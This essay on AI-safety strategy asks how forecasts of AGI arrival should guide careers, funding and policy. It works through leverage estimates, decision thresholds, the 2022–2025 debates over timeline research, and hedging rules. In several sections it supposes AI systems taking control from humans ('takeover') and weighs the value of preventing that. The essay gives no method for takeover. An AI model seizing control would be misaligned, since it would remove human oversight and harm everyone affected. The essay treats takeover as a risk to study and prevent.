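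A related objection is that if AGI takes longer, other people will do more, but the planner may be able to do more too. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between 2.1 and 6 from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035. On Cotton-Barratt's first model, this growth fully offsets the loss of neglectedness only if everyone else's effort grows no faster. If total effort grew tenfold while the community grew sixfold, the community would have 60% of its earlier influence.

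An individual's influence can grow much faster. Many people in AI safety are still junior, as Delaney points out, and would have far more influence in ten years. A recent graduate's share of the total effort might rise even as the field expands, while a department head close to retirement can expect theirs to fall.

### Known actors and higher risk

Greenblatt's other reason, in Levin's summary, is that early arrival is easier to plan for. If AGI comes within two or three years, we probably know which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and who will be in power. People may also work better on a danger that feels concrete. Cotton-Barratt's five estimates of this advantage were fairly modest, with a median of 1.5 and one below 1.

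But an advocate can know who will decide and still be unable to persuade them. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules has a reason to plan for later dates. This matters for Levin's student, who wants to work in policy. If she thinks officials will be much more receptive after January 2029, her early leverage could easily fall below 1.2, even if early leverage is very high for a researcher at an AI company.

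Leading AI companies may be easier to influence now than later. Forethought notes that many people in AI safety work at these companies or collaborate with them. They would probably lose much of their influence if a government took over AI development or if the leading projects moved to China. The leverage available at a given arrival date therefore depends partly on who controls AI development.

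Another argument is that short timelines are more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. Society would have less time to prepare, and AI might improve very quickly once it was doing its own research. Taylor and MacAskill agree that the risk is probably higher, but they note that today's AIs may be unusually easy to train safely, because they learn from human writing and so acquire a good understanding of human values. A late AGI is more likely to come from some other method that lacks this advantage.

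Higher risk does not always mean higher leverage, however. A common model of success treats work as improving the odds of avoiding catastrophe, so that the same effort has different effects at different levels of risk. Here is what happens if a piece of work doubles those odds:

| Risk of catastrophe without the work | Risk with the work | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |
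| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

The same work does the most good when good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Someone who puts the risk of a bad outcome at 50% if AGI comes early and 20% if it comes late should expect the work to achieve nearly twice as much if AGI comes early. Someone who puts those risks at 90% and 50% should expect it to achieve about half as much if AGI comes early. Both think early AGI is more dangerous, but only the first person has a reason to concentrate on it.

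Delaney calls the pessimist's strategy "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, where an out is a card that could still win a losing game. Someone who thinks we are probably doomed should ask what the worlds where we survive have in common. If AGI took a long time to arrive in many of them, it may be best to prepare for a late arrival. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* warns against betting everything on one unlikely scheme, because in real life nobody knows all the options. Playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, such as policies that would slow the race between developers.

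The opposite reasoning applies to an optimist. Delaney points out that if the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, because that is when something is most likely to go badly wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20% chance AGI comes early, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 2% if it comes later. Early arrival then adds 6 percentage points to the total risk and later arrival adds 1.6, so nearly four-fifths of the risk comes from early arrival. If the risks were 95% and 70% instead, only a quarter would. An optimist who wants to prevent catastrophe may therefore have to spend most of her effort on a scenario she thinks is unlikely.

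Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines slightly stronger overall, and suggests that the field should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of its forecast rather than the median. The 30th percentile is around 2033 on Ord's distribution and early 2029 on the early 2026 version of Kokotajlo's. This rule is convenient, but like the median it leaves out the rest of the distribution, and Delaney acknowledges that in theory one should weigh an action's effects across all possible dates.

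### What is worth saving

These arguments all concern how much risk a person can remove. Taylor and MacAskill think the arguments neglect how good the future would be once the risk was gone. If AI does not take over, humanity might still end up under a dictatorship or lose billions of people to an engineered pandemic. Preventing a takeover is worth less in worlds where those outcomes are more likely.

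They separate two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making it less likely that AI takes control from humans. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if AI does not take over, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. In symbols, let *p* be the probability of avoiding takeover and *v* the value of the future if we do avoid it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a version of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets *v* on a scale where 0 is as bad as a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If our work changes *p*₀ to *p*₁ and *v*₀ to *v*₁, the total gain splits exactly into two parts:

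$$p_1v_1 - p_0v_0 = \underbrace{(p_1 - p_0)\,v_0}_{\text{takeover impact}} + \underbrace{p_1\,(v_1 - v_0)}_{\text{trajectory impact}}$$

Each part is a product, so a planner needs two numbers to compare arrival dates. Someone trying to prevent takeover should consider how good the future would be without a takeover, and someone trying to improve the future should consider how likely we are to avoid one.

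Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of the leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI in a world much like today's, with little government preparation and no binding international agreements. If it takes until the end of 2035, China might well be ahead, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and society will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it takes until the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI will have spread throughout the economy, and the improvements that follow will probably come more slowly.

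More time should help. Software improvements can feed back into AI research very quickly, while better chips take longer to design and manufacture. A late AI boom is more likely to depend on the slower processes, which gives institutions more warning and more chance to use AI's help. Researchers would also have eight or eighteen more years to study the problems. But a long wait also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could occur before anyone has the technology to prevent it, and it gives authoritarian governments more time to catch up.

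### The estimate, factor by factor

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for each date. Each probability is conditional on AI not having taken over and on the problems in the rows above it not having occurred. Multiplying the four gives the relative value of preventing a takeover. They leave out a fifth factor because they assume it is the same for all three dates, so the ratios between dates are more meaningful than the totals.

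| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those values surviving reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
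| **All four, recalculated** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |

The first row covers fewer than twenty people controlling nearly all of the world's resources. Taylor starts with the chance that one country gains a decisive lead over all others. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one, and China a 10% chance, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045 she puts the American coup risk at 7% and China's chance of a decisive lead at 50%, and these two changes roughly cancel out.

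The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four factors multiply to about 0.157. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042 rather than the printed 0.043, a trivial difference. Correcting Taylor's total makes 2035 about 1.75 times as valuable as 2045 on her estimates, instead of the note's 1.93, while MacAskill's ratio is about 1.62. 2035 is worth about 31% more than 2027 on Taylor's figures and 56% more on MacAskill's, close to the published 29% and 54%. Both still rank 2035 highest and 2045 lowest.

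The ranking is not very robust. Taylor describes her numbers for values and reflection as "illegible guesses", and those two rows account for almost all of the advantage she gives 2035 over 2027. If she gave 2027 the same 65% and 55% that she gives 2035, the advantage would shrink from 31% to 4%. According to the note, the main drawback of short timelines is the risk of extreme concentration of power, but that row alone makes 2035 only about 5% more valuable than 2027 on her figures and 8% on MacAskill's. Concentration of power probably has some indirect effect too, since power in the hands of a hundred people would not be counted in the first row but would reduce the chance that any of them has good values.

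Before doing the exercise, Taylor and MacAskill thought the future would probably be best on long timelines, partly because they had not fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese lead would become. They now say that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily put short timelines first. They think the idea of including the value of the future in the calculation is their main contribution, more than any of the numbers. That seems right, because a reader who rejects every figure in the table still has to decide whether a world that avoids takeover in 2027 would be as good as one that avoids it in 2035.

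### Same forecast, different work

On these estimates, and ignoring which arrival date is more likely, someone trying to prevent takeover should focus on 2027 rather than 2035 only if she can remove roughly 30–55% more risk in the 2027 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. On very short timelines, the field would have more money than skilled people, so someone who already understands the problem would be hard to replace.

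Funders are in a different position because it is difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. New organisations need time to grow, and new researchers need training. In a slower transition, funders might also be able to hire large numbers of AIs that do research about as well as humans, which would avoid the delays of recruiting people. So Taylor and MacAskill suggest that funders plan for dates closer to 2035. Suppose a researcher and a funder both give the 2027 scenario 40%, the 2035 scenario 40% and the 2045 scenario 20%. They get very different results when they combine this forecast with invented figures for how much takeover risk each of them could remove and Taylor's recalculated values for the future.

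| Scenario | Shared probability | Value of the future | Risk the researcher removes (points) | Researcher's expected impact | Risk the funder removes (points) | Funder's expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 0.210 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2035 | 40% | 0.275 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2045 | 20% | 0.157 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 |

The researcher does the most good by preparing for advanced AI to arrive in 2027, while the funder does the most good by preparing for 2035. Neither is mistaken. They already agree about AI timelines, so discussing timelines further would not lead them to prepare for the same year.

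People who work on improving the future, rather than preventing takeover, might reasonably choose an even later date. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively suggest about 2045, because we are more likely to avoid takeover if we have longer to prepare, and they are unsure whether improving the future would be easier or harder by then. But this suggestion is based only on leverage, not on how likely each date is. If the chance of avoiding takeover rose from 75% in 2035 to 85% in 2045, the later scenario would have only 13% more leverage, so anyone who thought it half as likely should still concentrate on 2035.

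Leverage also changes as the dates get closer. Someone preparing for the 2027 scenario had almost two years when Forethought published its note in January 2026, but has about thirteen months by December. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues make that scenario much more probable than it looked in January, but people now have less time to train for it. The group calls for pausing or substantially slowing the most advanced AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An official or a company researcher might be able to help with that immediately, while a student would first need to find a job.

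Delaney reaches the same view about specialisation. People in leading AI companies and important government posts should concentrate more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. A seventeen-year-old who believes AGI will probably arrive by 2029 might still do the most good by preparing for 2040, because she may be able to do very little before 2029.

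## When a different forecast would change the decision

That seventeen-year-old can ignore most news about AI timelines. If forecasters moved their median from 2029 to 2031, she would still prepare for 2040. An official about to leave her post for a two-year degree might change her mind over the same news, because she is closer to a decision threshold, the probability at which a different action becomes the better choice.

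### One threshold, worked through

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two research programmes. The slow one does 10 units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. The fast one does 4 units either way. If *q* is the probability of late arrival, the slow programme has an expected value of 10*q*, so it is the better choice when

$$10q > 4, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.4$$

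The threshold is therefore 40%. A foundation that puts the probability of late arrival at 70% expects 7 units from the slow programme and 4 from the fast one. If a new forecast raises its estimate to 80%, it expects 8 units from the slow programme instead of 7, but it still funds the same programme. It would switch to the fast programme only if its estimate fell below 40%.

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing. If the foundation could find out for certain when AI will arrive, there is a 70% chance that it would learn that arrival is late, fund the slow programme and get 10 units, and a 30% chance that it would learn that arrival is early, fund the fast one and get 4. That averages 8.2 units, compared with 7 for choosing now, so perfect foresight is worth 1.2 units. The whole gain comes from early arrival, when the foundation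 would otherwise have achieved nothing.

| Chance of late arrival | Best choice now | Expected value now | With perfect foresight | Value of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fast | 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | Either | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | Slow | 7 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | Slow | 8 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | Slow | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

Foresight is worth most at the threshold, where the foundation is most likely to choose wrongly. Real forecasting research is worth much less than foresight. A study that would move the foundation's estimate from 70% to either 60% or 80% has no value for this decision, because the foundation would fund the slow programme either way. A study with a two-in-three chance of raising the estimate to 90%, and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 30%, is worth a third of a unit (⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 4 = 7.33, against 7). Whether that justifies the study depends on the size of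 a unit. An evening of somebody's time would be too little, but a million dollars' worth of good might be enough.

The student organiser preferred the first-year course to helping with job applications when she used Kokotajlo's early 2026 probabilities and her first set of values. She should switch to helping with applications if the chance of AGI before January 2029 rises from 28% to above 38% and the probabilities of later dates fall in proportion. Some of the November 2026 forecasts put that chance above 38%.

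### The 2022 case against timeline research

In the first half of 2022 a run of new systems, among them the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM, set people arguing about whether AGI was closer than they had thought. That July, Miles Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, suggested that they were putting too much effort into the question. Brundage worked on AI policy at OpenAI and had done some timeline research himself. He gave six reasons to expect less from more of it:

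1. The most useful result was already in. Surveys, books and government reports had shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and what remained was mostly precision.
2. Slightly better evidence would not persuade people who had shrugged off the existing evidence, and governments could act without a consensus.
3. People can believe a forecast and still find little to do with it.
4. Within a reasonable range of dates, most of the right actions are the same.
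5. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where more confidence about timelines would have helped much.
6. Effective altruists could damage their reputation by investing too heavily in what looks like speculation.

Brundage called the last reason the weakest and the fifth the most hand-wavy. The first reason fits the threshold example well. Someone may change career if her estimate of the chance of AGI in her lifetime rises from near zero to 10%, but probably not if it rises from 60% to 70%.

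He had direct experience of the third. He and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare very much, because people still had to examine each system, discover risks that nobody could have anticipated, and coordinate with other organisations. This is good evidence about people who already work at an AI company, but weaker evidence about everyone else, since an outsider may need the forecast to decide whether to work at one.

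Brundage's argument rests mostly on the fourth reason. He listed work worth doing quickly on any timeline, such as improving risk assessment and getting competent people into government. He accepted that one year and a hundred years would call for different plans, but he rarely saw smaller differences matter. A reader replied that the goals on his list may not depend on timelines, but many specific choices do. The reader reported saying about once a week that a career or recruitment decision "all depends on AI timelines". Even if everyone agrees on getting good people into government, a student still has to choose between applying now and finishing a degree first.

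Alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, published in August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth estimated that it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the field's best current idea. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas, whether it is ten years away or a hundred. Training new people takes longer, so he put the cut-off for that decision at about five years. If AGI is further away than that, the field should recruit brilliant beginners and invest heavily in mentoring. If it is closer, experienced people who can contribute immediately are a better bet.

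Commenters found two gaps in Wentworth's argument. Daniel Paleka pointed out that AGI is more likely to resemble current models if it arrives early. This affects what is worth studying, because a method for interpreting today's models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters but thought researchers should forecast it directly rather than infer it from an arrival date. Another commenter said that some research, such as working out what it means for a system to be an agent, produces useful results only after years. Wentworth doubted this because he expected important theoretical progress to come from subproblems that block many approaches at once, so that solving one helps short-term projects as well. If he is wrong, researchers have more thresholds to consider than the two he gave.

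His argument also holds only while forecasts are far from his thresholds. They were when he wrote it, because most forecasters were very confident that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months. But anyone who accepts even the low end of the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, 35% before 2028, has to take the 18-month cut-off seriously, and Wentworth's own reasoning then makes timelines relevant to research. The cut-off may also be shorter now, because AI does much of the programming, and he agreed in the comments that quicker implementation of ideas would shorten the period that matters.

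### Shulman's reply: the size of the bet

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, replied in the comments on *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* that some projects are so expensive they could use up nearly all of effective altruists' money. For such projects, doubling the chance of powerful AI within a given period doubles the amount worth paying for a result that matters only if the AI arrives in that period. A funder who would pay at most $50 million at a 20% chance should pay up to $100 million at 40%.

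Brundage asked for examples. Shulman said that AI laboratories and chip production could each absorb tens of billions of dollars a year or more, and that American political spending could absorb billions. He also named biosecurity projects, such as protective equipment and better detection of new diseases, which compete with AI projects for the same money. Brundage thought that backing a favoured laboratory might still make sense on longer timelines, because it could shape norms and public attitudes. But he conceded that such spending could be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work he had in mind, and said that in a rewrite he would probably include it as a prominent counterexample.

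Shulman also pointed out that AGI timelines reduce the importance of anything that takes effect slowly. A technology that takes 30 years to take effect loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. This follows from the payoff-delay formula, since the chance that AGI takes more than 30 years must then be below 50%.

Wentworth was not convinced by Shulman's most dramatic example, buying up the world's chips. He reasoned that chip companies would raise prices within months and production within about two years, and that new companies would enter the market in about five. The purchase would therefore gain little time, and the plan would make sense only if AGI were less than about five years away. He is probably right, but this doesn't refute Shulman's argument, because a funder who cares only about the next five years still needs to know whether the chance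 of AGI in those years is 10% or 40%.

Brundage and Shulman were also thinking of different decision-makers. A person choosing between two jobs has one threshold, and a ten-point change in her forecast usually won't cross it. A foundation ranking two hundred grant applications has a threshold for nearly every pair of them, so the same change will almost certainly move a few grants above or below the funding cutoff.

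### The argument resumes in 2025

By April 2025, many more people expected AGI within a decade. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025), who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that anyone whose plan depended on every small forecast update probably had a bad plan. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out worse. They forgot that a project can do good before its peak, and that AGI may well arrive after the median forecast date.

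If an action is best at every plausible arrival date, there is no threshold at which a different forecast would change the choice, so information about dates is worth nothing to the person making the decision. Elmore thinks campaigning for a pause in the most advanced AI development is such an action.

Several of the replies challenged this. Caleb, a commenter who was not working on a pause, said that if he were, he would want to know how soon to expect an alarming accident and how quickly to use the movement's money and people. David Kristoffersson cited Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would achieve most. Elmore answered that trying to time the push is too clever, because a movement gains influence by using the influence it has. Another reader supported her with evidence from American politics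 that presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to pass more.

How much timelines matter to Elmore's campaign depends largely on who is right about this. If political influence grows with use, PauseAI should push as hard as it can whatever the date. The date matters a great deal if the movement has one good chance and can waste it. The comparison with presidents gives Elmore some support, but a president starts with far more power than a protest movement, so the result may not carry over.

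Other replies concerned how precise a forecast needs to be. David Manheim said that if society needs policies for 90% unemployment, it makes no difference whether it needs them in five years or seven. Todd agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans month by month, and thought that some could have ten times as much leverage by building skills and organisations into the 2030s. But he thought the shift to earlier expected dates between 2022 and 2024 was large enough for many people to reconsider their plans, and that direct work on AI had become more attractive than general movement building. He also disagreed with Elmore about who needs to hear the arguments, since most people outside her circle had never come across the case for short timelines.

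Levin, who later developed the idea of decision importance, made the most detailed objection. He shared her dislike of planning around a median, but he listed five questions that better timelines would help answer: who will be in office, whether anyone will remember what people say now, when leaving the field would mean giving up too much, when philanthropists should spend, and how similar the most important AIs will be to current ones. Manheim's two-year difference can matter a lot to the first question, because even if the policy is the same in either year, an election in between can change whom its supporters have to persuade.

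### Did Brundage get the evidence he asked for?

Brundage said three things would raise his opinion of timeline research: several cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of it, realistic examples of different timelines leading to substantially different policies, and timeline work that greatly helped other valuable work.

The clearest case is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would put nearly all its new effort into AGI, mainly because AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. General evidence that AGI might come this century could not have justified that change. But AI risk had been at the top of the organisation's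 list of problems since 2016, and it also gave reasons that don't depend on a particular date, such as how little work was being done on the problem.

The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" and explained that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030. It kept the strategy. Its forecast had moved by several years but, like the foundation's move from 70% to 80%, had not reached the threshold for changing the decision.

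80,000 Hours later narrowed its list of recommended jobs. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* gives short timelines as a reason, and the writer had become more confident after watching progress since Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. This is a second changed plan, but it comes from the same organisation and seems to have been prompted more by the models' progress than by research on timelines. Brundage asked for multiple cases, so this part of his request is only half met.

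There is now evidence of the second kind in the dispute over whether the United States should sell advanced AI chips to China. In March 2025, the International Center for Law and Economics (2025) called the timeline debate fundamental to the policy. If transformative AI is two or three years away, export controls could stop China from using advanced AI on a large scale when it matters most. The case for controls is less clear if transformative AI is a decade or more away.

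A year later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen...* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same conditional. It cites Jake Sullivan, a former US National Security Adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman, who would tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them if superintelligence is achievable. The commentary argued that progress had reached a plateau, so the main effect of strict controls would be to shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. Later FrontierMath scores and METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress show that this premise no longer holds. Anyone who accepted the commentary's reasoning in February now has grounds to reverse its recommendation.

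The chip dispute should count as an example, though Brundage might object that he asked about a narrower range of dates. His example was AGI that probably comes this century but probably not in the next few years, and the chip dispute is about whether it comes in the next few years. AGI that soon was an extreme case in 2022, but by late 2026 it is within the range of dates on which informed people disagree.

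A shorter timeline does not always favour the policy that sounds more urgent. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if AGI is close, it is too late to change who manufactures chips, and if it is far away, countries will gain more from using AI well. After discussion with readers, its author added that export controls probably do matter. Export controls can take effect much sooner, since a government can refuse an export licence this week but a chip factory takes years to build.

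As for the third kind, *AI 2027* combines a forecast with a detailed account of how companies and governments might behave. Elmore, who wanted people to talk much less about timelines, explicitly exempted it from her criticism. Levin reported that forecasting work had drawn attention to AGI inside governments. So Brundage got convincing evidence of the second and third kinds and some of the first, but none of it contradicts his view that refining a forecast by a few percentage points is usually a poor use of time.

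### Campos's two strategies

Later in 2022, Siméon Campos, who worked on AI governance, replied to Brundage by comparing what people should do if AGI was 5 to 10 years away with what they should do if it was at least 15 to 20 years away. He used 2030 as a convenient dividing line and gave each claim a rough percentage. For the strategies, the percentage is his confidence that the advice is better on that timeline than on the other, not the chance that it works.

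| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | One of fewer than 15 companies already trying (85%) | More companies, perhaps over 50 (90%), and some governments (80%) |
| Which country leads | The United States or Britain | China has a better chance than before (85%) |
| Supply of AI chips | Still in few hands (60%) | More suppliers |
| National policy | No strong positive effects (70%) | Worth working with governments (65%) |
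| Whom to recruit | Senior researchers and very motivated young people (80%) | A broad community (90%) |
| Whom to influence | The leading companies (75–85%) | Chinese researchers as well (80%) |
| The general public | Avoid publicising AGI risk (60%) | Publicise it, with the emphasis on the dangers |

He also thought that shorter timelines call for more gambling (75%). For example, if an important new organisation has good but not ideal founders, a funder who expects AGI after 2030 should wait a couple of years for better ones, while one who expects it sooner should go ahead.

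One reader called it close to indefensible to have "a timeline" instead of a probability distribution. He thought that on a sensible distribution, moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI arriving by any given date only a few percentage points, and that high-risk strategies look good only to people who are far too confident about the date. Campos agreed that funders should plan for the whole distribution, for example by supporting AI safety work in China even if they expect AGI soon. But he thought this was too demanding for individuals, who do better to pick a year by which they want their part of the problem solved.

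The objection is right in principle but overstated. Ord's distribution is among the broadest, and it gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years and 20% within five. Shifting it two years later would halve the chance of arrival within five years, from 20% to 10%. The same shift in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast would cut the chance of arrival by 2030 from 50% to about 27%. Changes of that size can easily move a probability across the threshold at which a decision changes.

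Campos's example about founders also has a threshold. Suppose the founders available now would achieve 6 units, and better ones, hired in two years, would achieve 10 if AGI has not arrived by then. If waiting has no other downside, the funder should wait unless the chance of AGI within two years is above 40%. In 2022 hardly anyone, even among people with short timelines, thought the chance was that high, so the reader was right to worry about this gamble. The November forecasts are close enough to 40% to make it a real decision. Weak founders can also do lasting harm to a field, which would raise the threshold.

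Campos's expectations have held up fairly well. He thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were the most likely to build AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which he had not picked, as the largest sources of AI innovation. Governments have not become serious rivals to these companies. By the Council's figures, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

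He also looks right about national policy so far, partly because he counted only strong measures, by which he meant something like forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training. In 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share certain models with the government before release, as Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The state laws described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* cover matters such as labelling AI-generated content and telling workers when AI has influenced a decision about them. Export controls are the most forceful national policy on AI, and people still disagree about whether they help.

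The claim about chips has held up less well. A few suppliers still matter enormously, but Campos cared about them because governments could regulate AI through them, and that has become harder. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes reports of widespread smuggling and calls it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint. According to Brookings, the Chinese company Zhipu has built a capable model entirely on domestic chips. A commenter also pointed out at the time that safety features built into chips would need years of development, then government support, then several more years for the new chips to replace the old ones. That is a long delay for a strategy meant for short timelines, and it relies on governments that Campos expected to be too slow. Campos replied that monitoring large training runs would not need new hardware.

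His advice to avoid publicising AGI risk no longer applies under the condition he set. He feared that publicity would alert governments to AGI's power and draw them into a race, and he said the advice applied only while they knew little about AGI. Governments now argue openly about superintelligence and chips.

The 2030 dividing line is also out of date. When Campos wrote, there was enough time before 2030 to train a student or change a company's culture. Only about three years remain, so someone who still expects AGI before 2030 should drop some of the projects in Campos's left-hand column as well.

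### Questions that can still change a plan

It is often easier to start with a choice and ask which facts about timing would reverse it. For some choices, a change in the forecast gradually strengthens or weakens the case for one option. In another reply to Elmore, a commenter named Oscar discussed people who specialise in winning over one American political party. A Republican holds the presidency until January 2029, and if each party has an even chance after that, a 28% chance of AGI in the current term means a 64% chance that it arrives under a Republican (28% plus half of 72%). If the chance for the current term rises to 50%, the chance that AGI arrives under a Republican rises to 75%. An organisation with ten lobbyists might reassign one in response, while a single lobbyist who already works with Republicans would carry on.

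Other choices have clearer thresholds. Wentworth's beginners need three to five years of study before they are likely to make important progress, and Levin's policy student should skip her master's degree if her leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it will be later. The table applies the same approach to the main strategic questions that timelines raise.

| Question | Answer that would change the action | What to do then | Who faces the choice |
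|---|---|---|---|
| Which US administration will make the main decisions? | Probably the current one, before January 2029 | Concentrate on people whom Republicans trust, instead of building contacts evenly in both parties | Lobbyists, policy groups and their funders |
| Will decision-makers remember what people say in public today? | Yes, because they will decide within a year or two | Put more into speeches, articles and campaigns, and less into long research and training projects | Campaigners, think tanks, researchers with a public following |
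| Which companies and countries will lead? | Probably a Chinese developer, or a company outside today's leading three | Build ties with Chinese researchers and newer companies, and rely less on contacts at the current leaders | Governance organisations, diplomats, people choosing an employer |
| Will trainees be ready in time? | No, most of the important work will come within three to five years | Recruit experienced people who can contribute at once, and teach fewer beginners | Training programmes, research managers, student organisers |
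| Can someone afford time away from the work? | No, her leverage in the next two years is clearly higher than it will be later | Take the job now and postpone the degree or sabbatical | Students, officials and researchers considering a break |

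## Hedging, robust actions and dividing the work

A planner may know the probability at which her decision would change and still have to act while her forecast is close to it. People often advise her to "hedge", but they use the word for several different things. Betting means acting as though AI will arrive at one particular time and accepting a poor result if it doesn't. Hedging means putting most of one's effort into preparing for the more likely dates and some into a less likely date for which being unprepared would be harmful. A robust action does acceptably well whenever AI arrives, though it may not be the best choice for any date.

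### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI arrives early, a 40% chance that it arrives in a middle period and a 40% chance that it arrives late. The foundation can spend its whole budget on a training programme whose benefits come slowly. It can hedge by moving a fifth of the budget into emergency plans, which are worth 5 units of good if AI arrives early, 1 if it arrives in the middle period and nothing if it arrives late. Or it can expand an existing team that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, which is worth 8 units whenever AI arrives.

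| Action | Early (20%) | Middle (40%) | Late (40%) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet: training only | 0 | 10 | 20 | **12** | 0 | 8 |
| Hedge: training plus emergency plans | 5 | 9 | 16 | 11 | 5 | **4** |
| Robust: testing team | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** | 12 |

Regret is the gap between the good an action does and the good the best action in the table would have done for the same AI arrival date. If AI arrives late, the testing team does 8 units of good and the best action, the training programme, would have done 20, so the testing team's regret is 12.

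Each action is best under a different rule. The training programme has the highest expected value, because its large gains for the later arrival dates outweigh a one-in-five chance of achieving nothing. The testing team has the best worst case. The hedge has the smallest maximum regret, since it is never more than 4 units worse than the best action.

The rules give different answers because they use different parts of the table. Only expected value uses the probabilities. The worst-case rule uses only each action's lowest number, so it would still select the testing team if early arrival had a one-in-a-thousand chance. The regret rule, unlike the worst-case rule, counts the 12 units lost by choosing the testing team if AI is late.

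A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose the foundation could also spend everything on emergency plans, which would yield 20 units if AI arrives early, 2 in the middle period and none if it arrives late. No rule would choose this option, but it raises the best possible result for early arrival from 8 to 20. The hedge's largest regret becomes 15 while the testing team's stays at 12, so the regret rule now favours the testing team, although neither action has changed.

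For a foundation that wants to do as much good as possible, expected value is usually the right starting point, and the hedge gives up one unit of it in exchange for protection against a bad outcome. One foundation among many can often skip the hedge because others may be preparing for early arrival. A national government has more reason to care about its worst case, since nobody else will protect its citizens if it has no plan.

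Whether an option counts as a hedge also depends on the forecast. If the chance of early arrival rose above one in three, with the rest divided equally between the other periods, mixing training with emergency plans would also have the highest expected value. If it rose above 60%, the testing team would have the highest expected value instead.

### Preparing too little and preparing too much

Governments often hear that they should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and the case against it in a RAND study. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may have to improvise rules in a crisis. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for technical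 staff and ways of testing AI, which are useful anyway.

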